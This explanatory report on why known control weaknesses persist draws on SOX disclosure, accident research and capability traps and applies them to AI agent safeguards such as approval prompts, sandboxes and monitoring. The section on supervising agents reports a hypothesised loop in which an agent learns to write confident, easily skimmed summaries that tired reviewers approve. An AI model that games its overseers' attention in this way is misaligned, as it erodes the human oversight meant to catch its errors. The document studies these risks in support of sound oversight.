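# Why known control weaknesses persist and what that predicts for AI agent safeguards

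## Controls, weaknesses and agent safeguards explained

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing records, rather than only answering questions. An agent safeguard is any control that an organisation places on what an agent does, whether a person carries it out (an employee who approves each command) or software does (a rule that blocks access to the payroll). Some of these safeguards have weaknesses that the organisation knows about, and many slow the work. The question to forecast is whether organisations will repair and keep such safeguards or let them lapse.

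AI agents are too new to have much of a record of known weaknesses going unfixed, but older kinds of controls have a long one. American public companies have had to disclose serious faults in their financial controls since 2002, and bank supervisors, government auditors, computer security specialists and hospitals also have records. The definitions start with company accounting because it has the most exact vocabulary of these fields.

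### What a control is

A control is a routine or mechanism meant to prevent or catch errors, fraud or harm. Suppose a firm requires two signatures on every payment above $10,000. Judging whether this rule protects the firm means asking whether the control exists, whether it operates, and whether anyone has tested it. The rule may be in the finance manual while the busy second signatory signs a stack of blank forms every Friday. The control then exists but does not operate, and a glance at the paperwork won't reveal this because each payment still carries two signatures.

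Auditors make a similar distinction. *AS 2201* is the standard for auditing financial controls issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit body that sets the rules for audits of American public companies. Under this standard, a control has a deficiency in design if it is missing but necessary, or if it would not achieve its purpose even if everyone followed it. The two-signature rule has this kind of deficiency if a clerk can avoid it by splitting an $18,000 invoice into two payments of $9,000. A deficiency in operation means that the control is well designed but people do not carry it out as designed, or that the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do it properly. The blank forms are an example, as is a second signatory who reads every invoice carefully but does not know what the goods should cost.

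Auditors can test a control in four ways, listed here from weakest evidence to strongest: asking the staff, watching them work, inspecting the documents, and performing the control again. In the example, performing it again means pulling a sample of old payments and checking each against its invoice and delivery note. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor may not conclude that a control works just because staff say so or because no false payment has turned up. The control still needs a direct test. A firm can sign blank forms for years without a loss because nobody has tried to cheat it, and its managers will see nothing wrong. The rules do allow a control to count as effective despite occasional lapses.

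Some controls are preventive and others are detective. A second signature is meant to stop a bad payment before the money leaves, while a monthly comparison of the firm's books with its bank statement finds the bad payment afterwards. Preventive controls usually make somebody wait, so they are exposed to production pressure, the push to deliver more or faster, which competes with the time people spend on controls.

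### The American disclosure system

Since the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have had to maintain cost-effective accounting controls. But Ge and McVay (2005) recount in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* that, before that Act, most companies had to disclose a serious deficiency publicly only when they changed auditors. Congress passed the Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Ge and McVay point out that it left the duty to maintain controls much as it was, but added duties to assess them and report the result. The Act therefore changed who knows about a broken control more than it changed which controls a company must have, so its record is useful for studying why known weaknesses persist.

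Section 302 took effect in August 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify, in each quarterly and annual report, that they have evaluated the company's controls and stated their conclusions. They must also disclose significant changes to the controls, including repairs. No auditor has to check this quarterly statement, though a manager who knowingly certifies a false one risks a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. Ge and McVay found 261 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness between August 2002 and November 2004, even without an outside check. Many of the weaknesses were as ordinary as the two-signature example. Companies often reported a lack of segregation of duties, meaning that one person could carry out steps that should require two people.

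Section 404 adds two yearly checks on a company's controls over financial reporting. Section 404(a) requires the management of every public company to assess whether the controls were effective at the end of the financial year and to publish its conclusion (the management assessment). Section 404(b) requires larger companies to also have an outside auditor test the controls and give an opinion on them (the auditor attestation). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists the thresholds in its review *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). A company needs the attestation if investors hold at least $700 million of its publicly traded shares, or at least $75 million when its yearly revenue is $100 million or more. "Emerging growth companies", with revenue below $1.235 billion, are exempt from the attestation for up to five years. A management assessment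 or auditor attestation that finds the controls ineffective is called an adverse report.

Both duties may shrink. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the attestation only from companies with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares and five years of reporting history. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) estimates that about 81 per cent of public companies would then be exempt, although they account for only 6.5 per cent of the value of publicly held shares. The SEC also proposed that month to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to PLI's *SEC Proposes Rules to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Section 302 certificates are attached to those reports, so companies would presumably file fewer of them. The semiannual reporting rule was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual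 Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised it for overstating the benefits.

Faults in controls are classed by severity into three grades, which determine who must be told about them. A deficiency is any fault in design or operation that keeps staff from preventing or catching errors in good time. A significant deficiency is one that deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's financial reporting. The SEC's *Definition of the Term Significant Deficiency* (2007) explains that the company need not disclose significant deficiencies to the public, but its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have told the outside auditor and the board's audit committee about those likely to affect its financial reporting. A material weakness, the most severe grade, is a deficiency or combination of deficiencies that leaves a "reasonable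 possibility" of a material misstatement going uncaught. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is large enough to matter to investors. The company must disclose any material weakness to the public, and management cannot call the controls effective if there is even one.

The grade given to a control fault depends on what could go wrong. A missing second signature is a deficiency at most at a branch that pays out $20,000 a year, but may be a material weakness at head office, even if every payment so far has been legitimate. Several small faults affecting the same account can add up to a material weakness. A second control that would catch the same error can lower the grade if it is precise enough.

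Classifying a deficiency takes judgement, and managers are the first to assess their own controls. *Failed Remediation of Material Weaknesses* (Imdieke, 2016) cites earlier research in which managers rated deficiencies as less severe than auditors did. Auditors have no duty to search for anything less severe than a material weakness. Published weaknesses are therefore a minimum, because they leave out faults that went undetected or were rated as less severe.

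### From finding a weakness to retesting the repair

Each year, company staff document how each control works and test it. The outside auditor, if there is one, then tests the controls again and repeats some of the company's own tests. Most of this happens before the financial year ends, but the annual assessment describes the controls only as they stand on the year's last day. A company that finds a weakness in May, repairs it in July and retests it in October can therefore report effective controls. The weaknesses that do appear in the assessment are those the company found too late, could not repair in time or chose to leave. They are probably harder to fix than the average weakness, so figures for how long reported weaknesses last may overstate how long weaknesses last in general.

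Remediation means repairing a weak control and testing that the repair works in operation. The testing can't be rushed, because the control has to operate before anyone can test it. A firm can test a daily reconciliation within weeks, but a control over closing the quarterly or yearly books operates only when the books close, so a company that repairs it in April may have to wait until the end of June to see it work. A company that wants outside confirmation before its next annual audit can hire its auditor to report on that one weakness. These engagements are voluntary under the PCAOB's *AS 6115*, which doesn't allow an opinion based on design alone. The auditor needs evidence that the new control has operated effectively, over a period long enough to judge it.

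Practice has sometimes fallen short of this. Imdieke describes a 2011 inspection in which the PCAOB faulted the accounting firm Ernst & Young for accepting that a client had repaired certain deficiencies before year-end. Ernst & Young had cited remedial steps that were still planned, and it had not checked whether anyone had taken them. Imdieke also found much less official guidance on repairing a weakness than on detecting one, which gives managers considerable discretion to decide when a repair is complete.

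A reported weakness can therefore be open, meaning that the company still acknowledges it, declared fixed but still broken, or actually fixed. A weakness has persisted when the company repeats it in its next report, so persistence is easy to count from the company's own reports. Failed remediation, where a company declares a weakness fixed and later events show that it was not, is much harder to see because outsiders can't tell a failed repair from a sound one when the company announces it.

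Imdieke gives the example of AirTran Holdings, the parent of an American airline. In March 2006 the company disclosed a material weakness in its accounting staff, who were too few and had too little expertise. By August it had disclosed another, in its accounting for fuel. In November it reported that it had filled the vacant posts, appointed a chief accounting officer and begun monthly reviews of fuel costs, and that it had remediated both weaknesses as of 30 September. Nine months later it restated three years of accounts, up to the end of 2006, because of errors in how it had recorded certain passenger revenues. It also corrected its fuel expense for the latest quarter by about $2.4 million. The fuel error could mean that the earlier repair was incomplete, but it could also mean that a detective control was working, since AirTran said its normal quarterly review had caught the mistake.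 The revenue errors are harder to excuse, because they continued through the year in which the company said its accounting staff was adequate.

Imdieke counts a repair as failed if the company later restates its accounts for the year of the repair or any of the next three years. By that measure, up to 18.5 per cent of the repairs in his sample failed. The measure misses controls that are still broken but have not let a large error through, and it may count a repair as failed when a new fault caused the error in a later year's accounts.

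### The kinds of agent safeguard

Most safeguards on AI agents closely resemble a control used in finance departments. The table gives an invented but typical example of each kind of safeguard and the business control most similar to it.

| Agent safeguard | Example | Nearest business control |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | A coding agent stops and asks the developer before it deletes a folder | The second signature on a payment |
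| Access limit | The agent's account can read customer records but cannot change them | Segregation of duties: the clerk who adds a supplier cannot also pay it |
| Sandbox | The agent runs its code in a sealed-off copy of the system with no internet connection | A petty-cash box, where the most the firm can lose is what the box holds |
| Logs and monitoring | Software records every command and alerts the security team when one touches a password file | The audit trail and the monthly bank reconciliation |
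| Human review of output | An engineer reads the agent's code before it goes live | A manager's review of accounting entries before they enter the books |
| Power to stop the agent | The employee on duty can cancel the agent's credentials and end its session | A stop-payment order at the bank |

An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse an agent's next action. It differs from the second signature mainly in frequency. A finance director may sign ten large payments in a week, while an agent on a long task can send its user as many requests in an hour. Access limits and sandboxes are software-enforced limits, which code applies without a person deciding each case. They don't require anyone's attention while the agent works, but they cause friction when the agent needs a file or website they block and someone has to decide whether to widen the limit.

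The three questions about the two-signature rule apply to agent safeguards with little change. An approval prompt exists if the software displays it, but it operates only if the person reads the request before pressing "allow". Logs exist once someone switches them on, but they work as a detective control only if a person or program examines them and somebody acts on the result. The power to stop an agent, unlike the other two, may go unused for months, so without a drill an organisation could discover during an emergency that the only employee with the necessary password has left.

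Software limits are also vulnerable if too many people can change them. Under the PCAOB's standard, an automated control generally carries less risk than one that depends on an individual, provided the general controls over the computer systems are effective. These include the rules on who may change a program or its settings. If any engineer can lift an access limit, its reliability still depends on the engineers' habits.

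Agent safeguards lack most of the disclosure requirements that apply to financial controls. Section 404 covers financial reporting, so it applies to an agent that posts entries to the ledger, but not to one that writes software or answers customers, unless that work affects the accounts. If a company discovers that its staff approve every prompt without reading it, section 404 does not require it to grade that weakness, disclose it or retest the fix, as long as the accounts are not at stake.

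There are four views on whether such a company will fix its safeguard and keep it. The first is that controls erode, because people feel production pressure every day, while the harm a control prevents is rare and mostly invisible. The second, more commercial view is that organisations maintain a safeguard for as long as it saves them more in losses, rework or lost customers than it costs in delay. The third is that a safeguard survives mainly where an auditor, regulator, insurer or customer checks it and can penalise the company if it is missing. The fourth is that software makes controls last, because a limit written into code keeps working when people are tired or in a hurry.

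## The case that oversight erodes under pressure to produce

The view that controls erode comes mostly from research on accidents, factories and automated plants. Its proponents describe people who take a shortcut to save a little time each day and get away with it for so long that it becomes the normal way to do the job, without anyone deciding to abandon the control.

### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

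*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives the most general account of this erosion. Jens Rasmussen, who had studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pictured work as movement inside a space bounded by financial failure, unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Inside that space, people have a good deal of freedom in how they do a task, and they keep trying small variations. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian motion, since on their own they would have no overall direction. But staff look for easier ways to do the job while managers press for lower costs, and both pressures push work away from the first two boundaries and towards unsafe operation.

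Hazardous plants usually have several layers of protection, and Rasmussen observed that breaching one layer has no visible effect because the others still hold. Suppose a company requires two signatures on each payment and also has an accountant who compares each payment with its invoice. The second signatory can sign blank forms, or the accountant can skim, without causing a loss as long as the other is thorough. Each may relax because of the other, and neither finds out that the other has relaxed until a false invoice gets past both. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences tend to degenerate wherever cost pressure dominates.

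Rasmussen drew this from reports on disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The ferry's managers had tolerated excess passengers, put crews under time pressure and moved the ship to a port that required a different docking procedure. Each decision saved time or money, and the people making these decisions could not easily see how they combined. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter such pressures, but only for as long as the campaigns continued. He also expected people to use up any extra safety margin. He had more hope for making the boundary of safe operation visible and letting staff practise near it.

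### How a known fault comes to look normal

The people in Rasmussen's cases often could not see the danger, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied engineers who saw a fault in the space shuttle, recorded it and kept flying the shuttle anyway. Hot gas had damaged the O-rings, rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, for years before a seal failed and destroyed Challenger in 1986. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank for years before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Vaughan reports in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about both problems and their histories.

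She calls this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it and judged it tolerable. When the shuttle returned safely, the judgement looked right, and the damage became part of the baseline for judging the next flight. Warnings were easy to discount because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, or the damage had an odd cause that seemed unlikely to recur, or it happened so often that it seemed a normal part of how the shuttle worked. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers also tried to solve the O-ring problem with heat-resistant putty, and that the shuttle's repeated safe returns persuaded NASA that the risk was acceptable.

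This account differs from the familiar story that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Vaughan's 1996 book refuted that story using the documentary record, according to The Field Guide's online summary, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. If she is right, penalties for wrongdoing would have done little, since the managers believed they were following the rules. The prison term for knowingly certifying a false statement about a company's controls likewise doesn't apply to an executive who sincerely believes the controls work.

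Vaughan names two conditions that let the pattern continue. One was a "culture of production", in which NASA had to keep to its launch schedule partly to secure its yearly funding from Congress. The other was what she calls structural secrecy. Senior reviewers depended on the project teams for engineering analysis, so each level of review passed the teams' conclusions upwards without being able to challenge them. But she notes that NASA always halted flights for a fault that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. It kept flying under schedule pressure when the danger was ambiguous. By the same reasoning, a safeguard whose failure causes immediate and obvious damage should be less likely to erode.

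NASA's safety reforms after Challenger also eroded, an example of what is called a failed remediation in company accounting. A presidential commission had asked for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety offices at its centres were still funded by the activities they oversaw. NASA added safety staff at first but cut them when budgets fell, and each successful mission made the cuts easier to justify. Columbia broke up 17 years after Challenger.

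The official report on Columbia reached much the same conclusions as Vaughan, but this is weak confirmation because she worked on the investigation's staff and largely wrote the chapter comparing the Columbia and Challenger accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). She also warns that after a second disaster, people notice the reforms that failed and overlook any mistakes that the reforms prevented.

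### What automation takes from its supervisors

Supervision can also fail when nobody skips a required step. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered operators who watch over an automated chemical plant or aircraft and take control when something goes wrong. She pointed out that these operators lose their skill because the machine now does the work they used to practise on. They then have to step in when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. They also lack context. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this.

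Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it an impossible task to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better and faster decisions than a person. The operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

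She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned before automation, which later recruits would not have. This part of her case is an inference from how memory and skill work, as she did not follow operators over the years to measure the loss. She recommended that operators practise, either at the real controls for part of each shift or on a simulator. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators so rarely intervene. A company that bought automation to save labour would have to pay people to rehearse a job the machine already does well, and that training is an obvious thing to cut when money or time runs short.

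### The capability trap

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, management researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explain why organisations find it so hard to protect time for upkeep. They call the mechanism the capability trap.

A team's output depends on how many hours it works and how much it produces per hour, which Repenning and Sterman call capability. Capability declines unless someone maintains it, because machines wear and procedures go out of date. When output falls short of the target, a manager can ask for more work or for a better process. More work raises output immediately, while improvement may take months, may fail, and reduces output at first because people have to stop producing to do it. Managers therefore tend to ask for more work. Staff give up breaks and evenings, and when those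 run out they take time from maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises, and nothing bad happens during what Repenning and Sterman call the grace period, because a machine that misses a service still runs. Then breakdowns and defects increase, output falls short again, and the team has even less time for upkeep than before.

An example invented for this report, including its numbers, makes the timing clearer. A reviewer works 40 hours a week and spends M of them on upkeep of her checks (updating checklists, retesting alerts and practising on old cases). She properly reviews (40 − M) × C files a week, where C is her capability in files per hour. Each week she loses 4 per cent of her capability and regains 0.008 for each hour of upkeep, so next week's C is 0.96C + 0.008M. With M = 5 and C = 1, the loss and the gain are both 0.04, so C stays at 1 and she reviews 35 files a week indefinitely.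 Then her manager cuts M to 0.

| Weeks after the cut | Capability (C) | Files reviewed | Running total compared with 35 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 40.0 | +5.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 38.4 | +8.4 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36.9 | +10.3 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 35.4 | +10.7 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 34.0 | +9.6 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 32.6 | +7.2 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 31.3 | +3.6 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 30.1 | −1.4 |

Output drops below its old level only in the fourth week after the cut, and total output stays ahead of what it would otherwise have been until the seventh. A manager who looks back after a month therefore sees more than ten extra files and no harm. By the time the total falls behind, the cut is seven weeks old, and the manager may well look for a more recent cause.

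Reversing the cut also looks like a mistake at first. If the manager restores the five hours in week 5, output that week falls to 28.5 files, compared with 32.6 if the cut had stayed in place. Output under the restored schedule isn't higher until week 8, and it takes about 46 weeks to return to 34. The exact figures depend on the invented rates, and the formula can't show how much upkeep is best. It leaves out diminishing returns, so it would assign half the reviewer's week to upkeep. But in any process where capability fades slowly, output will rise at first when upkeep is neglected and fall at first when it is restored.

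Real oversight may be worse off than the example because the manager may never see the fall. If neglected checks make reviews shallower rather than slower, the reviewer still passes 40 files a week, but with errors that nobody caught.

Repenning and Sterman also explain why managers blame the workers. Suppose a manager pressures staff to put in six more productive hours per person per week. They find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and four by dropping training and improvement. The manager sees only the extra output and concludes that people had been idling for six hours a week, three times the true figure. When output later falls, the manager blames the workers again, because they are in plain view and the maintenance was skipped months earlier, and adds more pressure. The staff respond by hiding their shortcuts, and a manager who discovers one feels justified in distrusting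 them. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects, hoping that somebody else's would come out first.

Much of the theory comes from one division of an American carmaker. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, drew on 64 interviews about two improvement programmes led by the same executive. The factory programme cut average manufacturing time from about 15 days to less than one, which shows that organisations can escape the capability trap. The product development programme largely failed. Engineers said they had no time to learn the new process, while their managers complained of poor discipline. The researchers chose these programmes because one was a dramatic success and the other was not, and they held the interviews after both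 had ended. The study is good evidence of how the trap works, but not of how common it is.

The earlier article describes a known problem that went unfixed for eight years. BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, was burning off butane, and people on the team that eventually stopped it had known about the waste and how to stop it all that time. The fix took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Repenning and Sterman say the only barrier was a belief that there was no time for improvement. The case suggests that companies don't always fix a problem even when fixing it would pay. The refinery's wider maintenance programme had followed the pattern in the example, with costs rising 30 per cent in its first six months. Managers kept going because they had already played a simulation game in which things got worse before they got better.

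### Supervising AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026. They argue that current agent designs wear down the people who are supposed to oversee them. Two of the three are researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, and the other is at the research institute Data & Society.

The argument starts with the user's two roles. Someone who gives an agent a task wants it finished, but also has to judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and users who keep approving its requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Because the agent does the underlying work, the user also gets less practice at it and becomes worse at noticing the agent's mistakes. A break may restore a tired user's attention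 but won't restore lost expertise, so the two problems need different remedies.

Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop in training. Developers often use approvals to judge an agent's performance. If they also train the agent on those approvals, a tired user's careless "yes" counts as a success, and the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept.

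The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite supports parts of this argument better than the whole. They describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. That shows people taking shortcuts, but not that their oversight got worse over time. Developers' complaints that supervising agents is stultifying don't show a decline either. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which is a different activity from checking an agent's actions. The evidence on lost skills comes largely from other kinds of automation. None of this evidence establishes whether the same person catches fewer of an agent's errors after six months than in the first week. Mitchell and colleagues call for research on this, and they present the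 training loop as a possibility.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but how quickly people adapt to it still has to be measured. If agents improve faster than their supervisors decline, oversight could also get worse while the number of accidents falls.

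The paper's proposed remedies include enforced breaks, regular work without AI, reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output, and known errors planted in an agent's work to test whether the reviewer catches them. Most of these take time, so the same production pressure that erodes oversight could erode them too.

### What would count against drift

Much of the evidence for drift comes from organisations that researchers studied because something had gone wrong. An investigator who works backwards from an accident will find broken rules and missed warnings. But Rasmussen himself held that people at work practically never follow rules to the letter, and that after an accident it is easy to find somebody who broke one. Safe organisations presumably have plenty of broken rules too, so showing that shortcuts lead to disaster would require counting them in organisations where no disaster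 happened.

Hindsight also makes the theories hard to refute. The safety researchers Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that when major accidents have contradicted accepted models of safety, people have explained them afterwards as fitting a model they already had. Similarly, the abstract of *The Capability Trap* extends that theory far beyond factories, to abused children, a fatal bridge collapse in Minnesota and the American health care system. The mechanism may be that general, but because the theory is so easy to apply in hindsight, it needs to be tested on predictions made in advance.

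Other researchers have studied organisations that did not fail. Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that research on "high-reliability organisations" began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. In 1991 her colleague Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described three cases: American air traffic control, flight operations on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and the electricity grid of the Californian company Pacific Gas and Electric. According to The Field Guide's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, all three ran hazardous technology to a failure-free standard and were far more reliable than organisation theory implied. Karl Weick and two colleagues later attributed such records to "collective mindfulness", the habit of staying alert to small failures. In their account, summarised in The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*,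 people have to achieve reliability again and again.

These cases refute the claim that erosion is inevitable, but the pressure may still be constant, since a standard that people must keep re-establishing would presumably slip if they stopped. The sample is also biased, because the researchers picked organisations with good records. One of them, Pacific Gas and Electric, pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its power lines had started. Air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews practise their skills on every shift and often learn of a mistake within minutes, advantages that someone supervising an AI agent usually lacks.

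Proponents of the drift view can attribute any lapse to pressure and any lasting standard to counter-pressure, so a fair test has to specify in advance what would count against the view. It also has to measure how well the control works at the start, because a control that never worked has not eroded. An organisation could plant known errors in the work of its AI agents every month for two years, in teams with different workloads, no outside inspector and no recent accident. If the drift view is right, reviewers will catch a shrinking share of the errors, and the share will shrink fastest in the busiest teams. Steady catch rates in the busy teams would be strong evidence against it.

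Field data on approval prompts are a weaker test, because a rising approval rate could mean users have grown careless or agents have improved. Company filings offer a rough test for older controls. If production pressure determines which weaknesses get fixed, many reported weaknesses should remain a year later, and the companies under the most strain should be the slowest to fix them.

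## Two rival explanations of why a control is kept: it pays, or outsiders check it

When a weakness is still open after a year, managers may have chosen to leave it, either because they calculated that the repair would cost more than it saved or because nobody outside the company was looking. Both explanations assume that managers respond to costs and benefits, but they differ on whether managers keep a control because of the losses it prevents or to avoid trouble when an outsider checks.

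### Weaknesses that cost more to fix than to leave

The loudest advocates of the cost view have been smaller American public companies and their allies. They mostly accept that controls are useful, but object to the price. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued in 2007 that section 404 applied the same requirements to every public company, so small companies paid far more in proportion to their size. It also complained that auditors, fearing lawsuits, tested every procedure whether or not it could affect the accounts. It favoured a bill that would have let smaller companies opt out of section 404 if they kept controls suited to their size and risk. Fox News reported in 2006, citing GAO figures, that the smallest companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents.

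The best early evidence on cost is Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010). Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares could delay compliance, so Iliev compared companies just above that line with companies just below it, which should otherwise have been similar. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, reports his estimate that compliance raised audit fees by 86 per cent in 2004, or about $528,000 for a company with a market value of $135 million. Companies that complied reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had hoped, but Iliev found that compliance lowered the market value of small firms on balance.

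His estimate covers only small companies, includes start-up costs and predates the rule changes that made attestation cheaper in 2007. The GAO's more recent figure is lower, with audit fees rising by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year a company lost its exemption from auditor attestation. But one biotechnology company expected its audit fees to double to $1 million, with another $400,000 in internal costs. A company with no product to sell yet would otherwise spend that money on research.

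The cost view comes down to a rule. A company should repair a control, and keep it, if:

yearly cost of the control < cut in the yearly chance of a loss × size of the loss × share of the loss that the company bears

Suppose a control costs $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 million loss from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. That reduction is worth $400,000 a year (2 per cent of $20 million), so a company that bears the whole loss should pay for the control. If the possible loss were $8 million, the control would be worth $160,000 a year, and the company would do better to leave the weakness open.

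The probabilities in this calculation are hard to know. The company in this example has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a loss if it keeps the control, and a 74 per cent chance if it doesn't. Its managers can therefore learn very little from a decade without losses about whether they need the control. Imdieke, who ran internal audit at the bookseller Borders before he studied failed repairs, told Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business that the payoff from better controls often wasn't immediately apparent, and that managers at times invested the bare minimum as a result.

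A company may also leave a weakness open because another control, which auditors call a compensating control, covers the gap. Suppose the same company has a monthly bank reconciliation that would catch three quarters of the costly errors in time to prevent the loss. The yearly chance of a loss is then 0.75 per cent without the $200,000 control and 0.25 per cent with it. That half-point reduction is worth only $100,000, so the control now costs more than it saves.

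This reasoning holds only while the reconciliation works. If the accountant gets busy and catches only a quarter of the errors, the control that costs $200,000 is again worth $300,000, and the company should repair it. Rasmussen warned that such lapses are easy to miss, so a company that accepts a weakness because another control covers it needs to keep testing that other control.

### Who bears the loss

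The biggest difficulty for the cost view comes from the last term in the rule, the company's share of the loss. In the original example, the control costs $200,000 and is worth $400,000 to everyone together, but only $160,000 to a company that bears 40 per cent of the loss. That company will drop the control even though its total benefit exceeds its cost. In this example, a company will do so whenever outsiders bear more than half the loss, even if its managers estimate every probability correctly.

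Outsiders often bear much of the loss. When accounts are wrong, the victims include people who bought shares at an inflated price and banks that lent on false figures. Limited liability can shift even more of the loss to outsiders. A company worth $5 million cannot pay more than $5 million of a $20 million loss, so it bears at most a quarter, and the control is worth no more than $100,000 to it.

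*A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Hochberg, Sapienza and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2007) found that investors, who stood to lose from bad accounts, lobbied overwhelmingly for strict rules. Shares in companies whose insiders lobbied against the Act outperformed those of similar companies as it passed, according to Coates and Srinivasan. Investors apparently expected the rules to benefit those companies' shareholders. This needn't contradict Iliev's result, since the companies that lobbied were relatively large and could spread the fixed costs more widely.

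The SEC estimates that fewer than 6 per cent of exempt companies bought an auditor attestation voluntarily in 2024. This supports the cost view because it suggests that most did not think attestation worth the money. But the SEC cautions that companies may ignore benefits to outsiders, such as greater confidence among investors generally, and that managers' interests can differ from those of their shareholders. Low demand therefore shows that attestation isn't worth the money to the people who decide, but its total benefits could still exceed its cost.

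### What an outside check adds

Coates and Srinivasan explain that Section 404 relies on the pressure that follows disclosure to bring about repairs. On the outside-check view, this pressure gives a company a second reason to keep a control. The company keeps the control if it costs less than the losses it prevents plus the expected penalty for not having it, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty.

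For the company that bears 40 per cent of the loss, the control costs $40,000 a year more than it saves. If an auditor has a 20 per cent chance of finding the control missing, any penalty above $200,000 makes the control worth keeping. With a 2 per cent chance, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million. The penalty may be a fine, a lawsuit or a higher interest rate. If it falls on a manager personally, a sum that is trivial for the company can still change the decision.

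An outside check can also work without a penalty. A board must know about a weakness before it can order a repair, and an auditor who tests a control may tell managers that they misjudged the risk.

Disclosure can have these effects only if somebody first detects the weakness. An SEC staff study cited in the SEC proposal found that auditors find weaknesses that managers have not disclosed. But auditors also miss many weaknesses or let them pass. The GAO cites 2023 research on companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had given only 34 per cent of these companies an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before.

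The company then has to report honestly what it or its auditor has found. Imdieke told Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business that a small action may be enough to downgrade a material weakness to a deficiency that the company needn't disclose. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies whose misstatements stemmed from weak controls. Only a minority had acknowledged the weakness while their accounts were wrong, and that share fell over time.

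The outside-check view also requires readers to care about what they read, and here the evidence is more encouraging. Coates and Srinivasan cite studies in which companies that disclosed weaknesses paid more for debt and equity. Lenders also rewrote their loan contracts to depend less on the borrower's accounts and more on collateral and credit ratings. However, while two credit-rating representatives told the GAO that a voluntary attestation would raise their confidence in a company's reporting, another said it might not affect the rating.

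Finally, the reader's reaction must have consequences for someone who can repair the control. Each step can fail, so the chance of reaching a consequence falls with every step. If detection, honest reporting, a reader's concern and a consequence each had a 70 per cent chance of following the step before, only about 24 per cent of broken controls would lead to a consequence.

### Whether disclosure punishes honesty

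The assumption most open to challenge is that managers report honestly, because a manager who expects punishment for admitting a weakness has a reason to stay quiet. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) tested whether companies that admitted weaknesses fared better or worse than those that did not. They studied 659 companies that corrected their published accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses before the correction. The other 525 had not, although 314 of them acknowledged weaknesses once they made the correction.

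The researchers then compared what happened to the two groups, taking account of the size and duration of the misstatement and of the stock market's reaction to the correction. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* gives the results:

| Outcome | How much more likely for companies that had reported a weakness |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | about 6% |
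| Class-action lawsuit | 5–10% |
| New chief executive or chief financial officer within a year | 15–26% |
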